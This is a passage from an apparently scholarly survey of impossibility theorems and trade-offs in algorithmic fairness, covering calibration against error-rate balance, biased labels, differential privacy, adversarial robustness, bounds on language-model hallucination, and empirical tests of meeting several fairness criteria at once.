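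The case for a single threshold depends on mistakes being equally bad in both groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Long argues that the thresholds should differ when mistakes are more harmful in one group than in the other. Suppose a false positive is as bad as a false negative in group B but twice as bad in group A, perhaps because people in A have less money for bail. The formula then gives a threshold of 0.67 in A and 0.5 in B. This changes the error rates, but the calculation isn't designed to make them equal.

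### Error ratios as evidence

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that errors matter to fairness but does not claim that fairness requires equal error rates. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, because a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful finding of liability. For Hellman, equal predictive accuracy mainly helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant, while fairness usually concerns what the judge does.

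Hellman therefore compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. In the running example, the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate is 1 in group A and 0.12 in group B. The court uses the same threshold for both groups, though the difference might make it appear much more willing to flag people wrongly in group A. Because base rates also affect the ratio, Hellman treats a difference only as a reason to suspect unfairness. For example, the data may be biased, or the system may be compounding an earlier injustice.

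Hellman favours greater accuracy as the remedy, which may mean letting the algorithm use race to decide which other features to consider. Housing instability, for example, might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for black defendants.

If unequal error ratios are only evidence of unfairness, the theorems no longer create a dilemma, because a builder can investigate a gap without having to eliminate it. But it is hard to know how much to infer from a gap, since the ratios in the coin case are 3 and 1 even though nothing is wrong. An auditor would first have to work out how large a gap the base rates and the spread of risk would produce on their own.

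### When calibration matters for a decision

Hellman's division between belief and action works less well when people act on their own scores. In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) compare such a case with one in which a judge acts on other people's scores. They equate unfairness with wrongful discrimination, and hold that a practice not motivated by prejudice is wrongful discrimination only if it leaves a socially important group worse off.

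In the first case, a website estimates each user's chance of enjoying a film. Watching a film is worth 1 to people who enjoy it and −1 to people who don't, and skipping it is worth 0. A film with a chance p of being enjoyable is therefore worth 2p − 1 on average, and users should watch it if p exceeds 0.5. The scores are calibrated for women but not for men. Men who trust their scores will watch some films they should skip and skip some they should watch, so they are almost always worse off than women. Equal error rates would not prevent this. If men wrongly watch films with p = 0.1 and women wrongly watch films with p = 0.4, men lose an average of 0.8 per mistake and women lose 0.2.

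In the second case, a judge uses different thresholds for men and women to equalise the error rates, and keeps everyone labelled "high risk" in prison. The label is then not calibrated, because it corresponds to a different chance of reoffending for each sex. But Loi and Heitz conclude that the judge does not discriminate, because they count only the harm to people who would not have reoffended, and on average this harm is the same for men and women.

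Whether the judge is fair depends on which people one averages the harm over. In the running example, the rule with equal error rates flags 13.5% of the people without the outcome in each group. But false positives make up 6.8% of everyone in group A and 9.2% of everyone in group B, because a larger share of B lacks the outcome. Loi and Heitz acknowledge that harm can be averaged over the whole group, and show that equalising it this way doesn't require calibration either. In their example, though, only the label is uncalibrated. The score behind it can be calibrated for both sexes, so the judge's case does not show that courts can do without calibrated scores.

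Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, also denies that fairness always requires calibration. He argues that people don't think a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring necessarily means there is unfair bias, and he finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different.

### What a calibrated score can hide

A score can be calibrated and still treat a group badly. Suppose the outcome in the running example is repaying a loan, and a bank lends to everyone with a score above 0.5. Using the original score, the bank would lend to 200 people in group B, 160 of whom would repay. If the bank instead ignores the features that distinguish people in group B and gives each of them a score of 0.32, the group's base rate, the score remains calibrated within groups, but nobody in B gets a loan. Goel likewise concludes in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness* that calibration is generally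 desirable but gives little guarantee of equitable decisions.

This shows that calibration is not sufficient for fairness, which Hedden accepts. Other measures would show the problem with the bank's lending. The mean squared error rises from 0.16 to 0.19, and among people who would repay, 80% of those in group A get a loan and none of those in group B do. The last comparison is between error rates, so a criterion that fairness doesn't strictly require can still reveal a fault that calibration misses.

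Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the main argument for calibration, that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for members of different groups. Hu's objection is that everyone belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, people with a score of 8 out of 10 fall into eight groups of equal size, one for each combination of two races, two ages and two sexes. The score is calibrated by race and by age, since 80% of the people of each race and each age have the predicted outcome. But 92.5% of the men have it, compared with 67.5% of the women. Among 20-year-old white women like Emily, 70% have it. The meaning of Emily's score therefore depends on which of her groups one chooses, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem.

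Calibrating the score for more groups is only a partial solution. Only a perfect score is calibrated for every group, because the people an imperfect score gets wrong can be put into a group of their own, for which it is not calibrated. A defender could answer that calibration concerns fairness to groups, but Hu thinks that is little comfort to an individual with a misleading score. Error rates have the same problem, since they can be equal by race but unequal by sex. Hu's argument therefore weakens the case for giving calibration priority but doesn't resolve the conflict between the criteria.

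Benjamin Eva, another philosopher, would replace calibration with a looser condition. In an example that Hu discusses, an insurer gives drivers a risk score of 1/20 if they have good credit and 1/10 if they have bad credit. The true risk for young drivers is 3/80 regardless of credit. For old drivers it is 1/40 with good credit and 1/20 with bad credit. Old drivers are therefore safer than young drivers with a score of 1/20 but more dangerous than those with a score of 1/10. If the four groups are equally large, these differences cancel out, and Eva considers the score fair overall. Hu disagrees, because credit is unrelated to a young driver's risk and an old driver with good credit still gets too high a score compared with a young one.

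Eva's own criterion, base rate tracking, requires differences between groups' average scores to match the differences between their base rates. It is weaker than calibration, but Stewart, Eva and colleagues proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (2024) that it still conflicts with equal error rates (equalized odds). In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) found another weakening of calibration, called Spanning, that is compatible with equalized odds in non-trivial cases. Adopting Spanning would remove the conflict but would mean giving up full calibration.

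### Whether the data reflect real differences

Calibration and error rates are both measured against recorded outcomes, as if these were always correct. Suppose 40 out of every 100 people with a certain record reoffend in both groups, but the police arrest three quarters of the reoffenders in group A and only half of those in group B. For people with this record, a score calibrated to arrests is 0.3 in A and 0.2 in B. A court with a threshold of 0.25 would flag all of them in A and none in B, even though they reoffend at the same rate. An auditor with only the arrest data would find the score perfectly calibrated.

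In *The (Im)possibility of fairness* (2021), Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian argue that different value systems require different mechanisms for fair decisions. The choice of criterion then depends on beliefs about the data. People who believe that the records show true differences between groups have reason to want a score that reflects those differences, while people who believe that the groups behave alike and the records are distorted have reason to remove the difference, for instance through demographic parity.

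How much of the formal conflict remains depends on which belief is right. If the recorded difference is real, the theorems apply in full. If the true base rates are equal, one of the exceptions applies, so a score for actual reoffending could in principle be both calibrated and balanced. But the builder can't calculate that score from arrest records alone, and the criteria still conflict when an auditor checks them against those records.

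Arrest records cannot show which belief is correct, so the evidence has to come from other sources, such as surveys in which people report their own offences. Each belief may also be partly correct, with the records exaggerating a real difference.

Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining deliberation*, makes a similar point about the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. A conflict between two measures implies a conflict between values only if the measures capture those values. When builders care about something like whether a child is "at risk", they often have to use a rough substitute, which may be worse for one group than for another. Giving up some measured accuracy can then improve both real accuracy and fairness. In the arrest example, a score of 0.4 for everyone would look less accurate against the records but would match people's actual behavior.

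### Changing the decision as well as the model

Ben Green argues that the dilemma disappears if people can change the decision and its consequences as well as the model. In a 2018 passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Green and Hu had already objected that treating a conflict between statistics as a general impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory".

In the running example, the same error rates can have very different effects depending on what a flag leads to. If a flag adds twelve months to a sentence, the average sentences of people who would have stayed out of trouble differ by 1.7 months between the groups. If a flag means one month of supervision instead, the difference is about four days. If it means an offer of job training, the additional false positives in group A may even be an advantage.

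Hedden also favours addressing inequality outside the model. A city worried about the effect of a congestion charge on poor drivers can keep the charge and cut their taxes. A government can likewise keep a fair predictor and deal with inequality through other policies, such as criminal justice reform. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, similarly separates procedural fairness, which he bases on a single formal criterion, from distributive justice. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further and argues that the whole debate about making algorithms fair is misplaced. He thinks an algorithm's statistical properties have little clear connection with what happens to people, so critics should examine the organisations and politics around it.

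Calibration and balance still conflict whenever an authority sorts people by an imperfect score and the base rates differ. Reform can reduce the harm from unequal errors and may eventually narrow the difference in base rates, but the builder of a risk score rarely controls sentencing or taxes. Hedden notes that a company selling such a tool can recommend how to use it but often cannot enforce the advice. The company still has to choose which criteria its score will violate.

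## Proofs about accuracy, privacy, robustness and truthfulness

A builder who keeps only one fairness criterion avoids the conflicts between criteria, but that criterion can still conflict with accuracy or privacy. Accuracy can also conflict with robustness to attacks, and in language models calibration can conflict with telling the truth. Some of these results assume worst cases that a builder may never meet, so whether they apply to a given system depends on their assumptions.

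### Demographic parity and accuracy

If two groups have different base rates, a predictor that flags both at the same rate (demographic parity) must make some errors. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that the two groups' error rates then add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

Suppose a rule flags a share f of each group. If f is above a group's base rate p, at least f − p of the group must be false positives. If f is below p, at least p − f must be false negatives. The error rate is therefore at least |f − p| in each group, and

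error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |f − p_A| + |f − p_B| ≥ |p_A − p_B|.

In the running example, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 18 percentage points for any model that flags both groups at the same rate, however good its features. At least one group therefore has an error rate of 9% or more, and because the groups are equally large, overall accuracy cannot exceed 91%. Allowing a gap in flagging rates lowers the 18-point bound by the size of the gap.

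The bound starts from zero errors, so it understates the total for an imperfect score. Under the plain threshold, the two error rates add up to 40 points. Demographic parity raises the sum to at least 58 points and lowers accuracy from 80% to 71%.

Overall accuracy can also hide a high error rate in a small group. If group B made up a tenth of the population, a rule that was perfect for A and wrong about 18% of B would have an overall error rate of only 1.8%.

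Zhao and Gordon also trained a neural network on the Adult income data while a second network predicted each person's sex from the first network's internal features. Penalising the first network when the second predicted correctly cut the gap in flagging rates between men and women from 18.9 points to 3.2, and overall error rose only from 15.7% to 16.6%. A penalty ten times as large narrowed the gap only slightly further, to 2.8 points, but raised the error to 20.1%. The theorem doesn't explain this larger increase in error, since the bound is nearly the same for both penalties.

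### When the outcome is uncertain

Equal opportunity escapes this bound because a perfect predictor satisfies it. With uncertain outcomes it can still be costly. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021), in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, give an example that works for 800 loan applicants:

| Applicants | Number | Share who would repay |
| --- | --- | --- |
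| First group, weaker record | 300 | 45% |
| First group, stronger record | 100 | 75% |
| Second group, weaker record | 200 | 75% |
| Second group, stronger record | 200 | 80% |

The most accurate rule rejects only the 300 people in the top row and is right 68.8% of the time. It approves everyone in the second group who would repay, but only 75 of the 210 people in the first group who would. The most accurate way to equalise these shares is to approve the 300 as well, since nearly half of them would repay. The bank then approves everyone, without distinguishing between applicants, and is right 65% of the time, a loss of under four points. No rule that satisfies equal opportunity is more accurate.

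Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, proves a more general bound for any non-negative cost, such as an error rate or a waiting time. Take a subgroup in which even the best possible rule has an average cost of c. Let r be the average cost for everyone else divided by the average cost in the subgroup, so that r = 1 means equality. If r is at most 1,

overall cost ≥ r × c.

The subgroup's cost is at least c and everyone else's is r times the subgroup's, so the average cost is at least r × c when r is at most 1. When r exceeds 1, Than multiplies this bound by the share of people outside the subgroup.

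Whether accuracy conflicts with equal overall error rates depends on how much harder one group is to predict than the other, so Than's conclusion that "any decision rule is either bad or unfair" doesn't always hold. In the running example, the lowest possible error rate is 20% in both groups, and the plain threshold achieves it in both, so there is no conflict. Suppose new features reduce the lowest error rate to 5% in group A but don't help in B. The most accurate rule is then wrong 12.5% of the time overall, and equalising the error rates would mean deliberately raising A's to 20% without helping anyone in B.

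The same bound applies when the type of model, rather than the data, limits performance. If no model of the chosen type can do well on a subgroup, c is the lowest cost that type can reach on that subgroup, and a more flexible model may lower c.

Than also considers tasks for which a perfect rule exists but the learner sees only a finite sample. For every learner, there is some task on which the expected ratio r, with a minimum value imposed on its denominator, is at least 1/4. This bound doesn't support Than's interpretation that disparity is unavoidable, because equality gives a ratio of 1, which satisfies the bound, and a coin flip has the same error rate in every group. The theorem does rule out a learner that is accurate on every task, as the older "no free lunch" theorems do. Than's further claim that strict fairness can require exponentially more data depends on how quickly the imposed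 minimum shrinks as the sample grows. The learner's error doesn't depend on that minimum, so the claim is weak evidence about what fairness requires.

### Whether accuracy is measured against the right data

These bounds take the features and the recorded outcomes as given. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) attribute the trade-off to features that are noisier for a disadvantaged group, assuming that the labels are correct.

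In their example, an exam score has a standard deviation of 1. In the privileged group, qualified people average 4 and unqualified people average 0. In the disadvantaged group the averages are 4 and 1, so the exam separates the two less well. If half of each group is qualified, the most accurate cutoffs are 2 and 2.5, which miss 2.3% and 6.7% of qualified people. Lowering the second cutoff to 2 equalises these rates, but it raises the disadvantaged group's overall error from 6.7% to 9.1%.

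Dutta and colleagues prove that there are always "ideal" distributions for which the fair rule is also the most accurate. In the example, these distributions give the disadvantaged group the same averages as the privileged group, 4 and 0, and a cutoff of 2 is then most accurate for both groups. The proof does not show that such distributions describe any real applicants, and an employer who uses the fair cutoff today still hires more unqualified people. Better features are a more practical remedy, and they help exactly when they contain information about the outcome that the existing features lack. Adding a second test on which qualified people in the disadvantaged group average 2 and unqualified people average 1 would reduce that group's error from 6.7% to 5.7%.

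Wrong labels give a stronger reason to distrust measured accuracy. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, study records that mislabel some qualified people in a disadvantaged group as unqualified. Suppose groups A and B each have 500 promising people, of whom 400 are qualified, and 500 unpromising people, of whom 100 are. The records are correct for A but mislabel half of the qualified people in B. A builder choosing a rule for B would then see this:

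| Rule for group B | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Select the 500 promising people | 65% | 80% |
| Select nobody | 75% | 50% |

Ordinary training on the biased records produces a model that selects nobody in B. Adding an equal opportunity constraint corrects this mistake. The mislabelling removes the same proportion of qualified people from both halves of B, so selecting the promising people still has a true positive rate of 80% in both groups on the biased records. Under the constraint, selecting nobody in B would require selecting nobody in A as well, which would lower measured accuracy by 30 points in A and raise it by 10 in B.

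Blum and Stangl prove that this works for a range of biases if the true base rates are equal, the best rule errs equally often in both groups, the labels are not too noisy and group A is large enough. Equalized odds would fail in the example because, on the biased records, the correct rule appears to have a false positive rate of 20% in A and 40% in B.

Wick and colleagues also found in simulations that fairness and accuracy improved together when they tested on unbiased labels, according to *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025). *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) cites other projects that improved both by collecting more data or correcting for bias. Zhao and Gordon's bound still applies where true base rates differ.

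### Fairness and differential privacy

Differential privacy restricts how much one person's record can change the trained model, which also limits how closely the model can adapt to the people it serves. Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, concluded that a private learner cannot guarantee exact equality of opportunity and still be more accurate than a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same answer. Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a gap in their proof, because the population they constructed to violate the criterion satisfies it. Agarwal then proved a stronger theorem that also covers approximate fairness.

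The proof uses pure differential privacy, the version defined earlier by the factor e^ε. If training can produce a model from one dataset, it can also produce that model from a dataset with one record changed, because a positive probability divided by e^ε is still positive. Changing records one at a time can turn any dataset into any other, so training can produce the same set of models from every dataset.

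A guarantee of fairness then requires each of these models to be fair in every possible population. Only a constant classifier, which makes the same decision for everyone, meets this requirement. Suppose a model rejects loan applicants like Ann in the first group and approves applicants like Bob in the second. The model is grossly unfair in a population where nearly everyone in the first group resembles Ann and would repay, while nearly everyone in the second resembles Bob and would not.

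The theorem holds for any finite ε, even one too large to give any real privacy. This suggests that the conflict comes from demanding certainty, since even a one-in-a-billion chance of an unfair model counts as a failure. Cummings and colleagues show that a private learner can be accurate and approximately fair with high probability. Approximate differential privacy also avoids the conflict. It adds a small allowance δ to the limit on probabilities, so a model that is very unlikely under one dataset may be impossible under the next, which breaks the proof's chain from dataset to dataset. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) presents two algorithms that combine this kind of privacy with equalized odds.

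The strength of the privacy guarantee matters in other settings. *Tradeoffs in Privacy, Welfare, and Fairness for Facility Location* (2026) considers where to put a facility on a road with almost equal numbers of people living at each end. If one person moves, the majority switches ends, but a private procedure must choose almost as before. For one of the two arrangements, the paper's measure of unfairness is at least half the length of the road with probability at least 1/(1 + e^ε). This lower bound on the probability is 27% at ε = 1 and about 0.005% at ε = 10.

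### How much privacy noise can change fairness

*Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (Mangold, Perrot and colleagues, 2022) proves an upper limit on how much fairness is lost by adding privacy to an existing method. Privacy noise moves the model's parameters by a distance that shrinks as the training data grow. A small move changes only the decisions about people close to the boundary between yes and no, so fairness metrics cannot change much if few people are close to it. Apart from logarithmic factors, the limit is proportional to √k/n for a model with k parameters and n training records.

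Mangold and colleagues calculated that making a logistic regression model private at ε = 1 would, with 99% probability, change equalized odds by at most 0.0975 on a dataset of 182,339 celebrity photos and by at most 0.0026 on census data with about 1.5 million records. The limit applies in both directions, so the private model can't be much fairer than the original either. It doesn't guarantee fairness, because the original may be unfair. Extending the calculation to large neural networks would require a limit on how far the noise moves such a network, and they leave that problem open.

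Private learners can be much less accurate on small subgroups than they are overall. Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, study data with a few common types of people and many rare ones. They consider private learners that make no mistakes on types that appear more than once in the training data. For ε below 1.11 and δ below 0.01, in some populations such a learner has an overall error under 2.5% but an error at least 50 percentage points higher on the rare types.

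How often the rare types appear explains most of this. If each appears once on average, about 37% of them never appear in the training data and another 37% appear exactly once. An ordinary learner can memorise a type from one record, but a private learner cannot, because privacy limits the influence of any single record. Neither can learn about types that never appear, so privacy isn't responsible for the whole gap. The result is compatible with the limit from Mangold and colleagues, which shrinks when the data grow and the groups stay fixed, because in Sanyal and colleagues' populations the number of rare types grows with the data.

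Noise can even narrow a gap between groups. Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, add noise to the features and compare how well the best classifier for each group can then separate its positive and negative classes. For normally distributed features, the outcome depends on how far apart the two classes are and how widely each is spread. Two of their examples correspond to these error rates, if each group's classes are equally common:

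| | First group | Second group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Example 1, no noise | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| Example 1, noise with variance 1 | 0.08% | 7.4% |
| Example 2, no noise | 18% | almost 0% |
| Example 2, noise with variance 2.04 | 20% | 20% |

In the first example, the noise makes the second group's classes hard to tell apart because they are close together. In the second, the noise removes the gap between the groups entirely, but by making predictions worse for both. Nichani and colleagues describe this as privacy helping fairness, although few people in either group would see it as an improvement.

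### Accuracy and resistance to attack

Robustness can conflict with accuracy even when there is only one group. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) constructed a simple case in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. In it, a classifier has to tell apart two equally common classes, +1 and −1. One feature equals the correct class 95% of the time and the opposite class otherwise. There are also, say, 10,000 weak features, each following a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean 0.03 for class +1 or −0.03 for class −1.

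A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time, but averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise and gives an accuracy of 99.9%. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves the weak features' means from 0.03 to −0.03, or the reverse, and the accuracy of the average falls to 0.1%. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

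No classifier can get the best of both. To exceed 95% accuracy, it must sometimes trust the weak features when they disagree with the reliable one, and the attacker can create that disagreement whenever it suits. If the reliable feature is right with probability p and the classifier's ordinary error rate is δ, then

accuracy under attack ≤ δ × p/(1 − p).

For p = 95%, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack. More training data won't help, because the limit applies even if the builder knows the distributions exactly. But against a weaker attacker, limited to shifts of 0.01, the average of the weak features is still right 97.7% of the time, which is more often than the reliable feature.

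Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on real images. If every two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, an image that an attacker moves by less than r remains closer to its own class than to any other. A classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class is then perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to such attacks. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, images from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks in experiments typically change each pixel by at most 0.031. Yang and colleagues found similar separation in three other image datasets, and concluded that the trade-off seen in practice comes from training methods rather than the data.

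The measured separation is weaker evidence than it appears, since data from Tsipras and colleagues' own example would pass the same check. In a sample of tens of thousands, any two cases from different classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one of the 10,000 features, yet shifts of 0.06 defeat every highly accurate classifier. The classes must remain apart among all the images that could occur, and no finite sample can establish that. The case for images also rests partly on the observation that people still recognise a photo after changes too small for them to notice. But constructing the classifier in the proof requires knowing every possible image of each class, so the proof gives no method for training one.

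### Calibration and false statements

Calibration and truthfulness can also conflict in language models. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove a lower limit on how often a calibrated language model makes false statements. Calibration here means that, among statements the model is about equally likely to generate, the total probability matches how often such statements occur in real text.

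The limit concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. Suppose a training text consists of true statements about birthdays, and 20% of them are about people the text mentions only once. By a standard estimate due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, about 20% of new statements from the same source would be about people the training text doesn't mention.

About 20% of a calibrated model's statements must therefore be about new people. Nothing in the training text makes any of the 365 possible dates more likely for them, so the model picks the right one about once in 365 tries. Nearly 20% of its statements are false, although the training text contains no errors. A model that only repeated its training text would never state a false birthday, but it wouldn't be calibrated, because it would assign no probability to new statements.

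The proof assumes that false statements greatly outnumber true ones among those the model hasn't seen, and that the training text gives little indication of which are true. It doesn't cover facts that follow a rule, such as sums, or facts that appear many times in the text. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one version of the limit becomes vacuous when the training text is large compared with the number of unseen statements, unless the probabilities of the unseen statements also meet a certain condition.

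*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to models that answer questions. A model that produces only valid answers could also judge whether a given answer is valid, so generating answers is at least as hard as judging them. Under the paper's assumptions, the rate of false answers is at least about twice the error rate on that yes-or-no task, minus some correction terms. The analysis also covers models that reason or search for information.

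Even so, a finished product can avoid making things up by declining to answer. Suppose a model knows 80% of the birthdays on a test. If it guesses the rest, it gets 80.05% right and 19.95% wrong. If it answers "I don't know" instead, it gets 80% right and none wrong. A test that counts only correct answers ranks the guessing model higher, and Kalai and colleagues argue that such tests are a major reason why guessing persists after training.

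They propose penalising wrong answers and announcing the penalty. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses k points and an abstention earns nothing, a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds k/(1 + k), which is 90% for a penalty of 9 points. The model is then no longer calibrated as an imitator of text, since real text rarely contains so many admissions of ignorance. But its confidence in its own answers must be well calibrated for it to abstain at the right times.

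The firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions that a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. This rate varies widely between current models, which suggests that guessing depends at least partly on a model's training and settings. A low rate isn't enough to make a model useful, since a model that never answered anything would score 0%.

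## Experiments that try to meet several fairness criteria at once

The exact proofs leave open whether real data allow several fairness criteria to hold at once, despite different base rates, if a builder accepts gaps of a few points. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that real data usually do, based on an equation, a computer count and a search through five datasets. Other researchers got less encouraging results from a harder test, in which they adjusted the scores of trained models.

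### How much room a tolerance leaves

Bell and colleagues start with accuracy, the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR). In a group with base rate p,

accuracy = 1 − p × FNR − (1 − p) × FPR.

They write this equation for two groups and subtract one from the other. Let a, n and f be group A's accuracy, FNR and FPR minus group B's. Rearranging gives

FPR_B − FNR_B = [a + p_A × n + (1 − p_A) × f]/(p_A − p_B).

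If none of the three gaps exceeds a tolerance t, the numerator is at most 2t. Within each group, the two error rates can then differ by at most 2t divided by the base-rate gap. In the running example, a tolerance of 5 points gives a limit of 10/18, or about 56 points.

On a plot of a group's FPR against its FNR, the pairs within this limit form a band around the diagonal. If g is the base-rate gap, the band covers a share

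4t/g − 4t²/g²

of all possible pairs. With a tolerance of 5 points, that is 80% of them in the running example and all of them if the base-rate gap is 10 points. With a tolerance of one point, the share in the running example falls to 21%.

Useful models may be hard to find even when the band is wide. In half of the band, the two error rates add up to more than 100%, which is worse than flagging people at random, and much of the other half may be unreachable with a given score. Equal accuracy is also compatible with equal error rates, as Defrance and De Bie's list shows; the classic conflict involves precision rather than accuracy.

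Bell and colleagues found no simple formula for the region when they replaced accuracy with precision, so they used a solver to count the combinations of whole-percentage rates that satisfy Chouldechova's identity in both groups, for base rates from 1% to 99%. The solver found 3,640 combinations with no tolerance, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. At 5 points, combinations were plentiful as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points. More of them had a precision of at least 75% (10,007) than below 25% (7,554).

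Bell and colleagues caution that the totals depend on the grid and recommend using them only for comparisons, though some comparisons are also doubtful. They report more solutions when base rates are near 50%, but the solver keeps only solutions in exact whole percentages, which are more common at some base rates than at others. At 50% the odds are 1 and drop out of the identity, while at 49% they are 49/51 and far fewer combinations come out as whole numbers.

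These results do not contradict the approximate theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, which weakens quickly as tolerances grow. The theorem's tolerances are proportions, and Bell and colleagues' experiments allowed differences of 20%. At ε = 0.2, the theorem restricts only populations whose base rates differ by more than 93 percentage points, and the largest difference in the experiments' data was 45. Even a tolerance of several points is large compared with the gaps that ordinary differences in base rates force on a model.

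### Searching five datasets for a fair list

Bell and colleagues then asked whether any list of people drawn from real data would pass. Their datasets cover Ukrainian school-leaving exams, students at two Portuguese schools, credit customers in Taiwan, patients at risk of diabetes in Bangladesh, and a US census survey. Together they give 32 combinations of an outcome to predict and an attribute such as sex, race or place of residence.

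For each combination, an integer program looked for k people to flag, with k running from 5% of the sample upwards. Each group's FPR, FNR and precision had to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. At least 30% of the people on the list had to be false positives, to imitate an imperfect model, and meeting the limits could not lower precision any further. Sorting the 32 results by base-rate gap gives this:

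| Largest base-rate gap between groups | Passed at every list size | Passed at some list sizes | Never passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 5 points | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 to 12 points | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Over 12 points | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Bell and colleagues emphasise that only three of the 32 combinations failed completely, but nearly half had base-rate gaps under 5 percentage points, where little conflict was likely. The gaps that made the subject controversial are larger, at 12 points between black and white defendants in Chouldechova's data and about 20 between men and women in the older census data on income. No combination with a gap above 12 points passed at every list size.

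The gap in percentage points between base rates is only a rough guide, because the limits are ratios. On the Ukrainian language exam, the base rates were 4.3% for girls and 10.7% for boys. The gap was only 6.4 points, but the odds differed by a factor of 2.7, and no list passed. For long travel times to work, the base rates of racial groups ranged from 48.5% to 69.2%. The odds differed by a factor of 2.4, and lists of up to 55% of the sample passed.

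A more serious weakness is that the program chose people by looking at their actual outcomes. Bell and colleagues reason that if a suitable list exists, some model could select it, since a function could assign the right answer to each person's row number. Such a model would have memorised the test and be useless for anyone new. A failure in this experiment is therefore more informative to a builder than a success, because if no list passes even when the outcomes are known, no model with the same precision can pass on those data. Meeting the criteria is harder with trained scores, and Jiang and Dobriban's lost several points of accuracy under 5-point limits.

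Sampling error also makes the results on the smaller datasets less certain. The diabetes data have 520 patients, and 90% of the women have the outcome, which leaves only about 19 women without it. One more false positive would raise the women's FPR by over 5 percentage points. The program used samples of the larger datasets to save time, but this doesn't seem to have affected the results. For three exam subjects, the results were the same with under 2,000 students as with more than 50,000.

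Bell and colleagues also divided the US data into eight groups by race and sex. The largest base-rate gap for income grew from 20 points to 30, and the longest list that passed shrank from 50% of the sample to 35%. For public medical coverage, though, lists of every size passed with eight groups, while only lists of up to 60% passed with four. This may be because the program compares each group only with the reference group, which lets two other groups differ by a factor of up to 1.5.

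### Why a short list makes the limits easier to meet

Many programmes have a fixed number of places, and Bell and colleagues found that fewer places made the limits easier to meet. They attribute this to precision, since shortening the list never lowers the precision of a calibrated score. Chouldechova's identity suggests another reason. If two groups have the same precision (PPV) and the same recall, which is another name for the true positive rate, then

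gap in FPR = difference in odds × (1 − PPV)/PPV × recall.

The gap is proportional to recall, so a list that misses most people with the outcome easily meets the limit. In the running example, at 80% precision, the gap stays under 5 points when recall is below 38%.

Suppose a programme has 300 places for the 2,000 people in the running example. It draws 183 people from group A and 117 from group B, by lottery among those with a score of 0.8. Precision is 80% and recall is 29% in both groups, while the FPR is 7.3% in group A and 3.4% in group B. The groups differ by less than 5 points on all three measures, but the programme misses 71% of the people with the outcome.

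Bell and colleagues chose ratio limits for the experiments because they are stricter about small FPRs. Without them, FPRs of 0.2% and 4% would count as close. But ratio limits are lenient when FNRs are near 100%. Suppose there are only 100 places, 47 for group A and 53 for group B. The FPRs are then 1.9% and 1.6%, and the FNRs are 92.5% and 86.8%, so every ratio is within the limits. Yet people in B who have the outcome are almost 1.8 times as likely to get a place as people in A who have it.

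Short lists also help to explain the findings of Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied four programmes that offer help to a limited number of cases:

- Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail.
- San Jose, California, has more than 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties, and too few inspectors to visit them all every year.
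- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in one region most likely to drop out, from yearly cohorts of about 300,000.
- The crowdfunding site DonorsChoose provided public data for a hypothetical programme to help 1,000 school projects at risk of missing their funding goals.

Before any adjustment, recall differed greatly between groups. In Kansas it was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and among Salvadoran students the disparity between those who were old for their grade and the rest reached 250%. Rodolfa and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group to equalise recall, keeping the total number of places fixed. They chose the thresholds on one cohort and tested them on a later one, as a real programme would have to. Recall became much more even, and overall precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings.

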